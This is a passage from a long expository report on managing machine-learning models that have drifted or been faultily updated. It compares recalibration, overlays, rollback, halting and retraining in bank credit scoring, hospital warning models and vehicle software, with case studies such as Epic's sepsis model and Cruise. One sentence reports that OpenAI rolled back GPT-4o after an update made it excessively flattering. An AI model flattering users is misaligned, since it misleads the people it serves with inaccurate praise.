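Even during a quick review, the bank must keep using a model it knows has drifted. Meanwhile, it can run the new model alongside the old one as a challenger, without using the new model's scores in decisions. Within days, staff can see which borrowers the two models score differently and look for errors in the data or the code.

Running the old and new models in parallel for six months will reveal many disagreements, but few can be resolved in that time. EU rules generally count a loan as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late, and many models predict default over the following year. Parallel running is also expensive, because the bank has to maintain two systems. The ECB lists ending it among the benefits of its reform, though a bank can still keep the old model for comparison after the switch.

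A lender can also tighten its cut-off. Suppose it accepts applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 5%, and recent results suggest that everyone's true odds of default are 1.5 times the predicted odds. To keep the true limit at 5%, it would have to lower the cut-off to about 3.4%. This has the same effect on decisions as an intercept correction, and the lender can undo it in a day. But the applicants it now rejects have true risks of between 5% and 7.3%, so more than nine in ten of them would have repaid. The lender also never observes whether they would have repaid, which makes it harder to tell later whether the tighter cut-off was right.

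Overlays can target one group. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, including 20 of the 1,000 who work in hospitality. Staff expect 60 of the hospitality workers to default, because restaurants have closed. The overlay adds 40 expected defaults in that group and brings the total to 240. An intercept correction could reach the same total, but it would also raise the predictions for the other 9,000 borrowers.

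An overlay can itself become an unreviewed model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance refers to "well-supported" and "conservative" adjustments. A sensible record would include the reason for the overlay, its amount, the approver and the expiry date. Once outcomes are known, the bank can compare them with the adjusted and unadjusted predictions to see whether the staff's judgement helped. An overlay that lowers estimated risk needs closer review because it may also save the bank money.

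### The pandemic in US credit card lending

The COVID-19 pandemic shows why both quick retraining and slow review can go wrong. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. In earlier recessions, job losses had led to missed payments, so a model trained on those years would have predicted a surge in missed payments. But the share of credit card balances at least 30 days late fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, according to Federal Reserve statistics. Government payments helped people keep up with their debts, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments without recording them as late. By 2024 the share was above 3%, although unemployment was around 4%.

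These figures describe balances, not the errors of any bank's model, but they show that a recent sample can be a poor guide to later conditions. An intercept correction fitted to mid-2021 data would have matched conditions at the time but predicted only about half the late payments seen three years later. A full refit could have done more damage by estimating that unemployment had almost no effect. An independent reviewer had good reason to ask what would happen when the support ended.

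However, the reviewer could not have known when that would be, and a long review risked delaying a new model until conditions had changed. If a bank had redesigned its model in April 2020 and waited 12 to 18 months for approval, the model would have come into use between April and October 2021, when late payments were near their lowest. A temporary overlay suited these conditions better. Staff could raise the estimates for borrowers in closed industries, allow for payment holidays that hid financial trouble, and revise both adjustments every few months, without building emergency conditions into the model as if they were normal.

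### Reviewing the procedure or the finished model

A bank supervisor reviews the finished change to a model, whereas a PCCP authorises a procedure for making future changes. The supervisor can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as training data drawn entirely from a period of government support. But each material change needs a new review, so a model may stay in use for months after its faults are known. A PCCP is faster but depends on the manufacturer having foreseen the right changes and tests. The ECB's new process falls between the two, since supervisors still examine the finished model but may do so after release. This works for capital requirements because a floor can limit the damage from a bad model until someone has checked it. There is no comparable way to cap how many patients a hospital's new model misses or how many applicants a lender's model wrongly rejects.

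## The case for rolling back

A hospital can limit how long a bad new model runs, even though it cannot cap how many patients the model misses. If a new version causes trouble, staff can restore the previous one and look for the cause afterwards. Engineers who run large online services already work this way, and supporters of rollback want institutions to treat a model like any other software release.

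Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that when a team at Google finds or reasonably suspects an error in a new release, it "rolls back first and investigates the problem second". The alternative is to roll forward by releasing a quick repair on top of the faulty version. Hilton advises against this because engineers make mistakes under pressure, and hasty repairs at Google have often failed or made things worse. Even a repair that works takes the service further from the last fully tested version.

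Rolling back also makes sense when the cause is unknown, because the latest change is a good first guess. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's reliability guide, new software or new settings trigger most of the company's incidents, so undoing the latest change will often end an incident before anyone understands it. Hilton relies on Google's own experience and doesn't count how often rollbacks and quick repairs succeeded.

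### How the practice works

A rollback is only quick if the team has prepared for it. Adapted to a hospital's warning model, the preparation looks like this:

1. The team stores each version of the model together with the code that prepares its inputs, the alert threshold and the settings. Google asks for reproducible builds, meaning that the same source material always produces the same software. A hospital that keeps only the old parameters may be unable to recreate the old predictions.
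2. The new version runs in shadow. It scores current patients silently while staff keep using the old one, and the team compares the two.
3. The team releases the new version to a small share of users. Google calls this stage a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect toxic gas. If a release fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%.
4. Before that release, the team chooses a few measures and sets limits for each. If the new version crosses a limit, the system pauses the release and restores the old version, or calls someone to decide.
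5. If the results stay within the limits, the team extends the release in stages.
6. The team rehearses the way back. Hilton recommends rolling back a healthy release if there hasn't been a rollback for a few weeks, because it is better to discover a broken procedure when nothing else is wrong. A hospital could rehearse on a copy that scores patients silently.

The limits in step 4 are hard to set. They have to stop bad releases without blocking good ones, and staff may start to ignore limits that are too strict. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures and choosing those that best reflect problems users would notice.

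Google also warns against switching everyone at once and comparing results before and after the switch. If a hospital changed versions on every ward in the first week of flu season, a rise in alerts could come from the flu or from the new model. Running both versions at the same time on similar wards avoids this problem. The team must also report results separately for each version, because a fault on one small ward hardly changes the hospital's overall figures.

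A canary is much less informative in a hospital than on a website. With 10,000 admissions a year, a 5% canary would cover about 42 patients a month, of whom about two would deteriorate. That is enough to catch a version that crashes or flags everyone, but not one whose sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. A shadow run is better for measuring accuracy because both versions score all 833 patients admitted each month. But nurses never see the shadow version's alerts, so the hospital also needs a canary to find out how they respond to them.

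### Is the earlier version still safe?

The case for rolling back depends on the earlier version still being safe, or at least safer than the new one. This is usually true of ordinary software, because the old release was working until recently and conditions have hardly changed since. Users also lose little by going without the new release for a few days, even if it turns out to be fine.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let G be the sensitivity that a good update adds to the old version, L the sensitivity that a faulty update takes away, and p the probability that the update is faulty. If missed patients are all that matters, rolling back is better when pL > (1 − p)G, or

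p > G/(G + L).

Suppose a faulty update would lower sensitivity by 20 percentage points. If a good update would raise it by only 1 point, the hospital should roll back once it thinks there is a 5% chance of a fault. But if the update was a response to drift and was meant to raise sensitivity from 70% back to 80%, a gain of 10 points, the threshold is 33%. The hospital therefore needs stronger evidence against the new model when the old one has drifted further.

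#### A faulty update

Suppose a programming mistake makes version 2 of the warning model ignore oxygen readings. The patients and the data feed haven't changed since last week, so version 1 should perform as it did then. Rollback works well here, and the hospital doesn't need to find the mistake first. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made it excessively flattering.

#### A changed population

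In the hospital example, the model has had the same parameters since launch, so no update caused the decline and there is none to undo. An unused prototype from the development period would be no better, since the developers fitted it to records at least as old as the current model's.

If the hospital had already retrained the model, it would have an earlier version to restore, but that version would be the drifted one. Restoring it would mean missing 150 patients a year again. The hospital might accept that for a few weeks if version 2 were worse, but rolling back would not restore the performance that the original reviewers approved.

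An old version can also fit current data better than a newer one if the drift was temporary. A lender that retrained on US credit card data from mid-2021 would have learned from a period of unusually few late payments. Once late payments had risen again, a version from before the pandemic might have been better calibrated. The lender could check this by running the stored version on recent loans whose outcomes it knows.

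#### A changed input format

The old version may not run correctly on new data. Hilton describes a release that requires changing a database's structure. If the team makes the change and then has to roll back, the old software has to run on a structure it was not built for, and nobody has tested the combination.

The medical equivalent can be dangerous because the model may keep producing plausible numbers. Suppose a laboratory switches its lactate results from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, and the hospital installs version 2 to handle the new unit. A normal result of 1 in the old unit is about 9 in the new one. If the hospital then restores version 1, the model will treat the 9 as a sign of critical illness and raise alerts for healthy patients.

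Hilton's solution is an intermediate release. The hospital would first install version 1.1, which has the same parameters as version 1 but can read both units. The laboratory would then switch units, and the hospital would install version 2 last. If version 2 failed, staff could return to 1.1 without asking the laboratory to change anything. This works only if someone tells the hospital about the switch in advance.

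### Tesla's release 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. Tesla described the sequence of events in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23 October, late | Tesla sends the release to drivers in its early-access programme |
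| Sunday morning | Drivers start to report false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking |
| Within hours | Tesla cancels the update on cars that have not installed it. On affected cars it disables the two features, restores an earlier version, or both |
| Sunday evening | Engineers reproduce the fault, find its cause and write a corrected version |
| Monday morning | After testing overnight, Tesla releases the corrected version and turns the features back on |
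| Tuesday 26 October | Tesla decides to declare a recall |

The fault began when two chips lost contact as a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes misjudged the speed of other vehicles, which made the car brake for no reason and risk being hit from behind. Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 affected cars and knew of no crashes or injuries. In its first filing, on 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 affected cars and stated that all but 17 already had the corrected version, so the recall was mostly a legal formality. Tesla planned to notify owners by letter on 28 December, two months after it fixed the fault.

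FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error* quotes NHTSA as saying Tesla had "uninstalled FSD 10.3". In its own account, Tesla doesn't specify how many cars returned to earlier software and how many only had features disabled. Disabling automatic braking stops false braking but also removes a protection against real collisions, so some drivers may have had less protection on Sunday than on Saturday morning.

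The Tesla case supports acting before the cause is known, but it weakens Hilton's argument against quick repairs. Tesla wrote, tested and released a repair about a day after the first reports, and it worked. The engineers could trigger the fault at will, so they could check that it was gone. A hospital can't check a repair for drift this way, because drift shows up only as a change in error rates across many patients.

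A smaller first stage might have exposed fewer people. About one in 300 affected cars produced a report. If reports arrived independently at that rate, a release to 1,000 cars would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one, and would have exposed over 90% fewer drivers. With only 100 cars, the chance of a report would have been 28%.

### Vehicle software in 2025 and 2026

Carmakers have since fixed several faults by releasing newer software rather than returning to an older version. *Rivian Recalling 24,000 US Vehicles Over Highway Assist Software Defect* (Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi, 2025) reports that the electric carmaker Rivian found a fault in an older version of its driver-assistance software. In one incident the system misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver lost control, though CBT News' *Rivian recalls more than 24,000 EVs over Highway Assist software defect* reports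 no injuries. A newer version fixed the problem. If Rivian later had trouble with that version, rolling back to the older one would restore the original fault.

In 2026, Tesla recalled 218,868 cars running software version 2026.8.6, according to Quartz (2026). The rear-view camera image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after the driver shifted into reverse. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* lists version 2026.8.6.1 or later as the remedy. Here too the company rolled forward, apparently with a small repair to the same release.

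Sometimes a manufacturer has to restrict use until a repair is ready or installed. A software fault in some Volvo hybrid and electric cars could cause a complete loss of braking downhill. NHTSA reported that Volvo had advised owners not to drive, and to turn off regenerative braking (which slows a car by using its motor as a generator), until they had installed the new software.

### UN Regulation 156

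UN Regulation 156 sets rules for vehicle software updates in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which is an operating mode without unreasonable risk. An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it and, if necessary, to recover.

It makes sense for the rule to allow either the previous version or a safe state, since the previous version may not always be usable. But the rule is about updates that fail to install, and it doesn't clearly cover one like Tesla's release 10.3, which installed correctly and then made cars brake for no reason.

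The regulation also requires a manufacturer to have a process for identifying which other systems interact with the one it is updating, and to check that the update is compatible with each vehicle's last known hardware and software. A hospital that ran the same checks before restoring an old model would probably notice that the laboratory had changed its units.

### Rollback in medical AI

The FDA raises the subject in one line of the December 2024 version of its guidance on PCCPs. In item 4.d.9 of Appendix A, the agency asks whether there will be "criteria and/or a plan to roll-back an update", if applicable. This is an example question, not a requirement. The guidance also describes six hypothetical devices, but no manufacturer in those examples releases an update and then withdraws it.

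The medical studies discussed so far compare retraining, recalibration and leaving a model alone, but none reports what happened when a hospital restored an earlier version. The case for rollback in medicine therefore rests mainly on experience with other software, where faults are easier to see and outcomes are known sooner.

The Fibresolve lung-scan software still uses version 1 for cases with missing measurements, so the old version keeps running on current scans. This makes the company more likely to notice if a new data format breaks the old version. Other manufacturers could get much of the same benefit by running the old version in shadow mode for some months after a release. They would have to pay to run two systems, but they could compare the versions on every new patient.

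### Practical obstacles

#### Results already given to patients

A rollback doesn't change predictions already made. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on ten of 300 patients. At that rate, if a hospital had used version 2 on 1,000 patients and then returned to version 1, version 1 would give about 33 of them a different answer. Someone would have to decide whether to contact those patients, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which answer was right.

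The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun past patients' data after an update and tell people about clinically meaningful differences. The same question applies after a rollback. A hospital can do this only if it stored the inputs and recorded which version produced each result. A lender has a similar problem with applicants whom the withdrawn model rejected, and it cannot simply take back the loans that the model approved.

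#### Staff who have adapted to the new version

Suppose version 2 fixed the false alarms for patients just back from surgery, and over several months the nurses stopped discounting those alerts. If the hospital restores version 1 overnight, the false alarms will return while the nurses still trust the alerts. They need to know on the same day which version is running and which weaknesses have returned.

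#### Systems that depend on the model

Rolling back a model may affect other software that uses its predictions. At the children's hospital in Perth, for example, switching from a recently retrained model back to the original could have disrupted bed planning, because the original's bed forecasts had worsened far more than its ranking of children.

Hilton recommends assuming that any system might roll back by one version. If version 2 of the warning model introduces a new output, the hospital's staffing software shouldn't rely on that output until version 3 is in use. A rollback from version 3 would then restore version 2, which still has the output.

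A hospital's vendor may also no longer offer the old version. Before buying a hosted model, the hospital should ask how long the vendor keeps earlier versions available and whether the hospital can choose when to switch.

#### Security fixes

A release often contains several changes. If version 2 of a model also fixed a security hole, restoring all of version 1 would reopen it. Google recommends small, self-contained releases partly because they are easier to undo. A vendor can apply this by releasing the model's parameters separately from the software around them, so that a hospital can restore the old parameters and keep the security fix. But the old parameters may never have run in the new software, so the vendor should test the combination before an emergency requires it.

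## The case for halting

When a hospital can't trust its current model and has no better version to install, it can switch the model off. Supporters of halting think this should be the default whenever a model is failing and nobody knows why. Staff can use last month's error rate to estimate next month's only if the cause of the errors has stopped changing, and they can't tell whether it has if they don't know the cause. Opponents reply that patients keep deteriorating while the model is off, and that whatever replaces it makes errors too.

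### The hospital's choice

Suppose the hospital's staff, working without the model, would catch 320 of the 500 patients who deteriorate each year and raise 600 false alarms.

| | Patients caught | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at launch | 400 | 100 | 950 |
| Drifted model | 350 | 150 | 1,425 |
| Unaided staff | 320 | 180 | 600 |

At launch, the model caught 80 more patients than unaided staff would have, but it also raised 350 more false alarms, or about four for each extra patient. The drifted model catches only 30 more patients and raises 825 more false alarms, or 27.5 for each extra patient. The choice therefore depends on whether catching one more patient is worth that many false alarms.

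If a nurse spends 20 minutes on each false alarm, 27.5 false alarms take about nine hours. If a missed patient costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, the drifted model is worth keeping unless a false alarm costs more than about $730. Few hospitals would put the cost that high, so on these figures the model should stay on while staff look for the cause of the drift.

But the figures hold only if nurses act on every alert. If nurses dismiss more than about one in 12 true alerts, and nothing else draws their attention to those patients, they will catch fewer patients with the drifted model than they would without it.

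The figures also hold only if the decline has stopped. The model has already lost ten points of sensitivity, and losing another six would leave it no better than unaided staff. Suppose the unknown cause might soon cut its sensitivity to 35%. Nurses who relied on it would then catch 175 patients a year, 145 fewer than without it. Counting only missed patients, halting is better if the probability of such a collapse is above 30/(30 + 145), or about 17%. An unexplained fault in the data feed could easily justify an estimate that high, but a slow change in the mix of patients probably would not.

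In a two-week halt, the hospital would miss about one extra patient on average, which may be acceptable if it gives staff time to check the data feed. However, the hospital couldn't tell from a short halt whether staff do better without the model, because the expected difference in a month is 2.5 patients and chance alone moves that difference by about four.

### The suspension of the Epic sepsis model

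In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from a sepsis model made by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the model's spurious alerts to concept drift, because COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee decided to switch the alerts off. According to Wong and colleagues, the decision came three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, and after nurses had reported too many alerts.

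The alert counts from 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, support the nurses' complaint. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Two weeks later there were 1,504 a day. The counts don't show whether the model was wrong, but Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection. Even an accurate alert might therefore have prompted the wrong response in a patient with COVID-19.

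Michigan probably gave up little by halting, because the model was already weak before the drift and undoing the drift would not have made it good. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by members of the same research group, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 6,971 stays, including those of 183 septic patients to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. That is 38 flagged stays for each of those patients.

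Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and, as the medical news site STAT reported, began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Some emergency departments were still running the first version in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use Epic's tool, and that it performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Independent evaluation has lagged behind this use. TechTarget describes a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, who searched for independent tests of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025. They found 22 studies, covering 34 sites, and noted that nobody had systematically evaluated the tools before.

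### Cruise's driverless taxis

Michigan stopped a model it was using itself, but in October 2023 a regulator stopped one that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was still expanding its use of. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

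On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because the video the department first saw had ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account, but two days later it stopped driverless operation throughout the United States.

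The fault had been in the software all along, so drift played no part. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it. The company estimated that the old software would have caused a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fault that rare would be weak grounds for a halt by itself. The better reason was that the regulator no longer trusted the company's account of what had happened, so it couldn't rely on the company's estimate of how often other faults might occur.

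Passengers also had a good fallback, because they could take a taxi with a driver. The halt did little harm to the public but was very expensive for Cruise. The company returned to the road in 2024 with human drivers, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December. A company that expects a halt to be so expensive has a strong motive to play down the faults that could lead to one.

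### A procedure for when both versions fail

*AEGIS*, published in October 2026, proposes written rules for medical models that developers retrain repeatedly. Each round produces two separate results. One is a decision about the new candidate, based mainly on a fixed set of test patients. The other is a possible alarm about the model already in use, based on newly collected patients. The team tried the procedure on a sepsis model with these thresholds:

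| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Candidate's sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first approved model's 72.3% |
| Conditional approval | Drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm | Released model's sensitivity on new patients is below 65% or has fallen 2 to 3 points below its result on the fixed set, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

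The drift score is the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution has shifted significantly. The first condition that applies to the candidate decides its result. The team calls the thresholds illustrative, but the 65% floor is sensible because it matches the published sensitivity of the simple early-warning scores that hospitals could use instead. A model below that floor is less sensitive than a plausible fallback.

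A rejection combined with an alarm means the released model is at risk and the candidate is not fit to replace it. According to the paper, this state needs escalation beyond an ordinary rollback. An earlier version might also fail on the new data, which would leave a halt as the main option. The procedure only issues the warning, so someone still has to switch the model off.

The first six rounds used ordinary data from one hospital, and all ended in approval. The team designed the next five to produce every possible decision.

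| Round | New data | Candidate's sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 70.2% | 0.00 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted inputs | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary patients | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted inputs and diagnoses | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

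#### The approval in round 8

In round 8, the released model failed on the distorted data while the candidate was approved. The approval was no evidence that the candidate would handle such data better than the released model, because the fixed test set contained none of it and only 100 of the candidate's 20,994 training records were distorted. The paper nonetheless argues that an alarm like the released model's failure strengthens the case for releasing the candidate.

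Under the rules in the paper's Methods section, the candidate should not have been approved, because its sensitivity was 2.6 points below the reference and the limit was 1.5. The round 7 candidate was only 2.1 points below, yet it went to clinical review. The paper attributes the different treatment to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, and acknowledges that the approved candidate would otherwise have gone to review. The main text never defines this deferral. The alarm about the old model appears to have relaxed the test for the new one when a careful check mattered most.

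#### Other weaknesses

The drift thresholds leave a gap, so a larger shift can lead to a more lenient decision. A candidate that passes the other checks gets only conditional approval at a drift score of 0.40 but full approval at 0.80. The team left the gap deliberately, to stop results from switching back and forth between conditional approval and alarm.

Rejecting a candidate also doesn't remove the data that spoiled it. In the sepsis test, every batch joined the training pool whatever the decision. After round 10, corrupted records made up about half the pool, so the next candidate would probably have failed too unless someone had removed them.

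The team also tested the drift score on real differences between two hospitals. At the 0.30 threshold, it detected none of the shifted batches with 100 patients, 11% of those with 200 and all of those with 500, with no false positives. The hospital in the example admits 500 patients in about 18 days. But none of the real shifts reached the score of 0.90 needed for an alarm, so a hospital would have to rely on the sensitivity checks, which need known outcomes.

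In a second test, on software that outlines brain tumours, real scans led to a rejection with an alarm. The alarm rule was cruder and applied whenever the candidate's score on new scans fell from one round to the next. The score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline, had fallen from 0.910 to 0.900. That would be a poor reason to halt the released model, because the score was still higher than in any round before those two.

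### Whether staff can still do the work

The hospital's estimate of 320 patients assumes that staff still have the skills they had before the model was introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption at four Polish clinics. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations with the new system.

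Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the difference was −10.5 to −1.6 points. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

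If the hospital's staff lost the same proportion of their unaided detections, they would catch about 252 patients instead of 320. The drifted model would then catch 98 more, with about eight false alarms for each additional patient instead of 27.5. Loss of skill can therefore make a reasonable halt harmful, though colonoscopy results may not apply to nurses watching for deterioration.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also thinks three months is a short time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't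 report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. Budzyń and two co-authors have since described the work as hypothesis-generating.

A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

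| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. But the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors may also have improved with practice, which would hide any loss of skill.

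Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. For a hospital, the Polish result would then be the better guide to the first days of a halt, and the Norwegian result to later months. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found only one study with direct evidence on loss of clinical skill, the Polish one.

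van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter to the journal that doctors who practise one task less may redirect their attention to others, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is off. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. The hospital could use such records to replace its guess of 320 with a measurement before it needs one.

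### Partial halts

A hospital can also switch a model off just for the patients on whom it does worse than the fallback. In an earlier example, 200 surgical and 300 medical patients deteriorated after the drift, and the old model caught 85% of the surgical patients and 60% of the medical ones. If unaided staff catch 64% of both groups, the hospital should keep the model for surgical patients and switch it off for medical ones. It would then catch 170 + 192 = 362 patients, compared with 350 if it left the model on for everyone and 320 if it stopped using it. But the hospital can do this only if it knows where the model fails, and it may not know that.

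Some models can withhold individual predictions. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that labels a case "indeterminate" if the patient's data look unfamiliar because of errors, gaps or drift. Staff then have to assess those patients themselves. This halts the model for one patient at a time, but it offers less protection against concept drift, because the inputs may still look normal.

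### Criteria for resuming

When the hospital halts the model, it should also decide what would end the halt. Otherwise it may turn the model back on because staff miss it, or leave it off because nobody wants to be responsible for restarting it. If possible, the model should keep scoring patients during the halt without alerting staff, so that the hospital can compare the model's predictions with outcomes that its alerts haven't influenced.

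A repaired model should be judged against the fallback, here unaided staff, as well as against its own original performance. Suppose the hospital wants good evidence that the repaired model catches more than the 64% of deteriorating patients that unaided staff catch. If the model's true sensitivity is back to 80%, about 50 deteriorating patients should be enough for an 80% chance of showing that it beats the staff, which takes five or six weeks. If its true sensitivity is still 70%, the hospital would need about 380 patients for the same chance, or nine months. A model that is only slightly better than the fallback may therefore stay off for a long time because nobody can prove that it helps.

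Good results are weaker evidence if nobody knows what caused the fault, because it may return. In that case, the hospital could bring the model back on a few wards first and set a lower limit for halting it again.

### Who has authority to stop a model

Michigan was able to act within weeks because nurses reported the problem and a committee had the power to respond. Many hospitals seem to lack such an arrangement. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts, and found no well-established system for monitoring or maintaining models. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

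Interviewees often thought that monitoring was someone else's job. A machine-learning researcher doubted that researchers should be responsible for it, and others thought IT departments were too busy keeping old software running. A legal expert said that relying on the doctor to catch errors is like sending every player except the goalkeeper off the pitch. Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals can benefit from not monitoring, because they may escape liability for harm they never knew about.

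The interviews dealt more with monitoring and maintenance than with the power to switch a model off, and 21 people can't represent every hospital. But a hospital that doesn't monitor a model is unlikely to stop it in time. One interviewee suggested copying the rules for US hospital laboratories, which must each appoint a director responsible for test quality. A hospital could likewise name one person responsible for each model. It would also make sense to let the nurse in charge of a ward pause alerts there immediately, but to require approval from the named person and a committee to restart them. Restarting needs more scrutiny because an unsafe restart could go unnoticed for months, while an unnecessary one-day pause does little harm.

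### Corrective duties in EU law

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system no longer meets the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and notify the authorities. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) explains that Article 72 requires providers to collect performance data after release. This monitoring should often supply the first warning that a system no longer complies.

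Article 26 separately requires a user, such as a hospital or bank, to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present such a risk, and to tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. However, under EU product law, a risk counts only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an unexplained fall in performance doesn't automatically require a halt. The hospital would still have to weigh the model's errors against its benefits.

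In July 2026 the EU delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's creditworthiness and until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A model sold to a private hospital before August 2028 and never updated could therefore drift indefinitely without coming under Article 20. If it is a medical device, the Medical Device Regulation already requires its manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it when it no longer meets that law's requirements.

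## Whether retrained models lose what they could do before

Supporters of retraining soon after drift point to the average gain in performance. Those who prefer small corrections, independent review or rollback worry that a new version will fail on cases the old one handled well. Both can be right about the same update, because average performance can improve while predictions for some patients get worse.

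### Counting negative flips

Suppose the hospital retrains its drifted warning model and runs both versions on the same year's patient records. The old version flags 350 of the 500 patients who deteriorate, and the new one flags 400.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Old version misses | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

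The gain of 50 patients consists of 90 new catches and 40 new misses. The 40 are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

(cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases).

Among deteriorating patients, the rate is 40/500, or 8%. The new version's sensitivity of 80% gives no hint of this.

The rate also depends on which patients the hospital counts. If the new version raises 300 false alarms for patients the old one correctly did not flag, the rate across all 10,000 admissions is 3.4%, and false alarms account for nearly nine-tenths of it. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate rate for patients who deteriorate.

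Yan and colleagues compare the share of cases that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong with the share expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. Of the 500 deteriorating patients here, the old version catches 70% and the new one misses 20%, so with unrelated errors the new version would miss 14%, or 70 patients, that the old one caught. The actual number is 40, which is lower because many of the same patients are easy for both versions to identify.

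### Why retrained models regress

#### Catastrophic forgetting

Training changes a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the cases it is trained on. If a hospital continues training its model on winter admissions alone, the training won't correct the model if it gets worse at recognising heatstroke. *Jointly exploring client drift and catastrophic forgetting in dynamic learning* attributes this kind of forgetting to a model adapting too strongly to its most recent training data.

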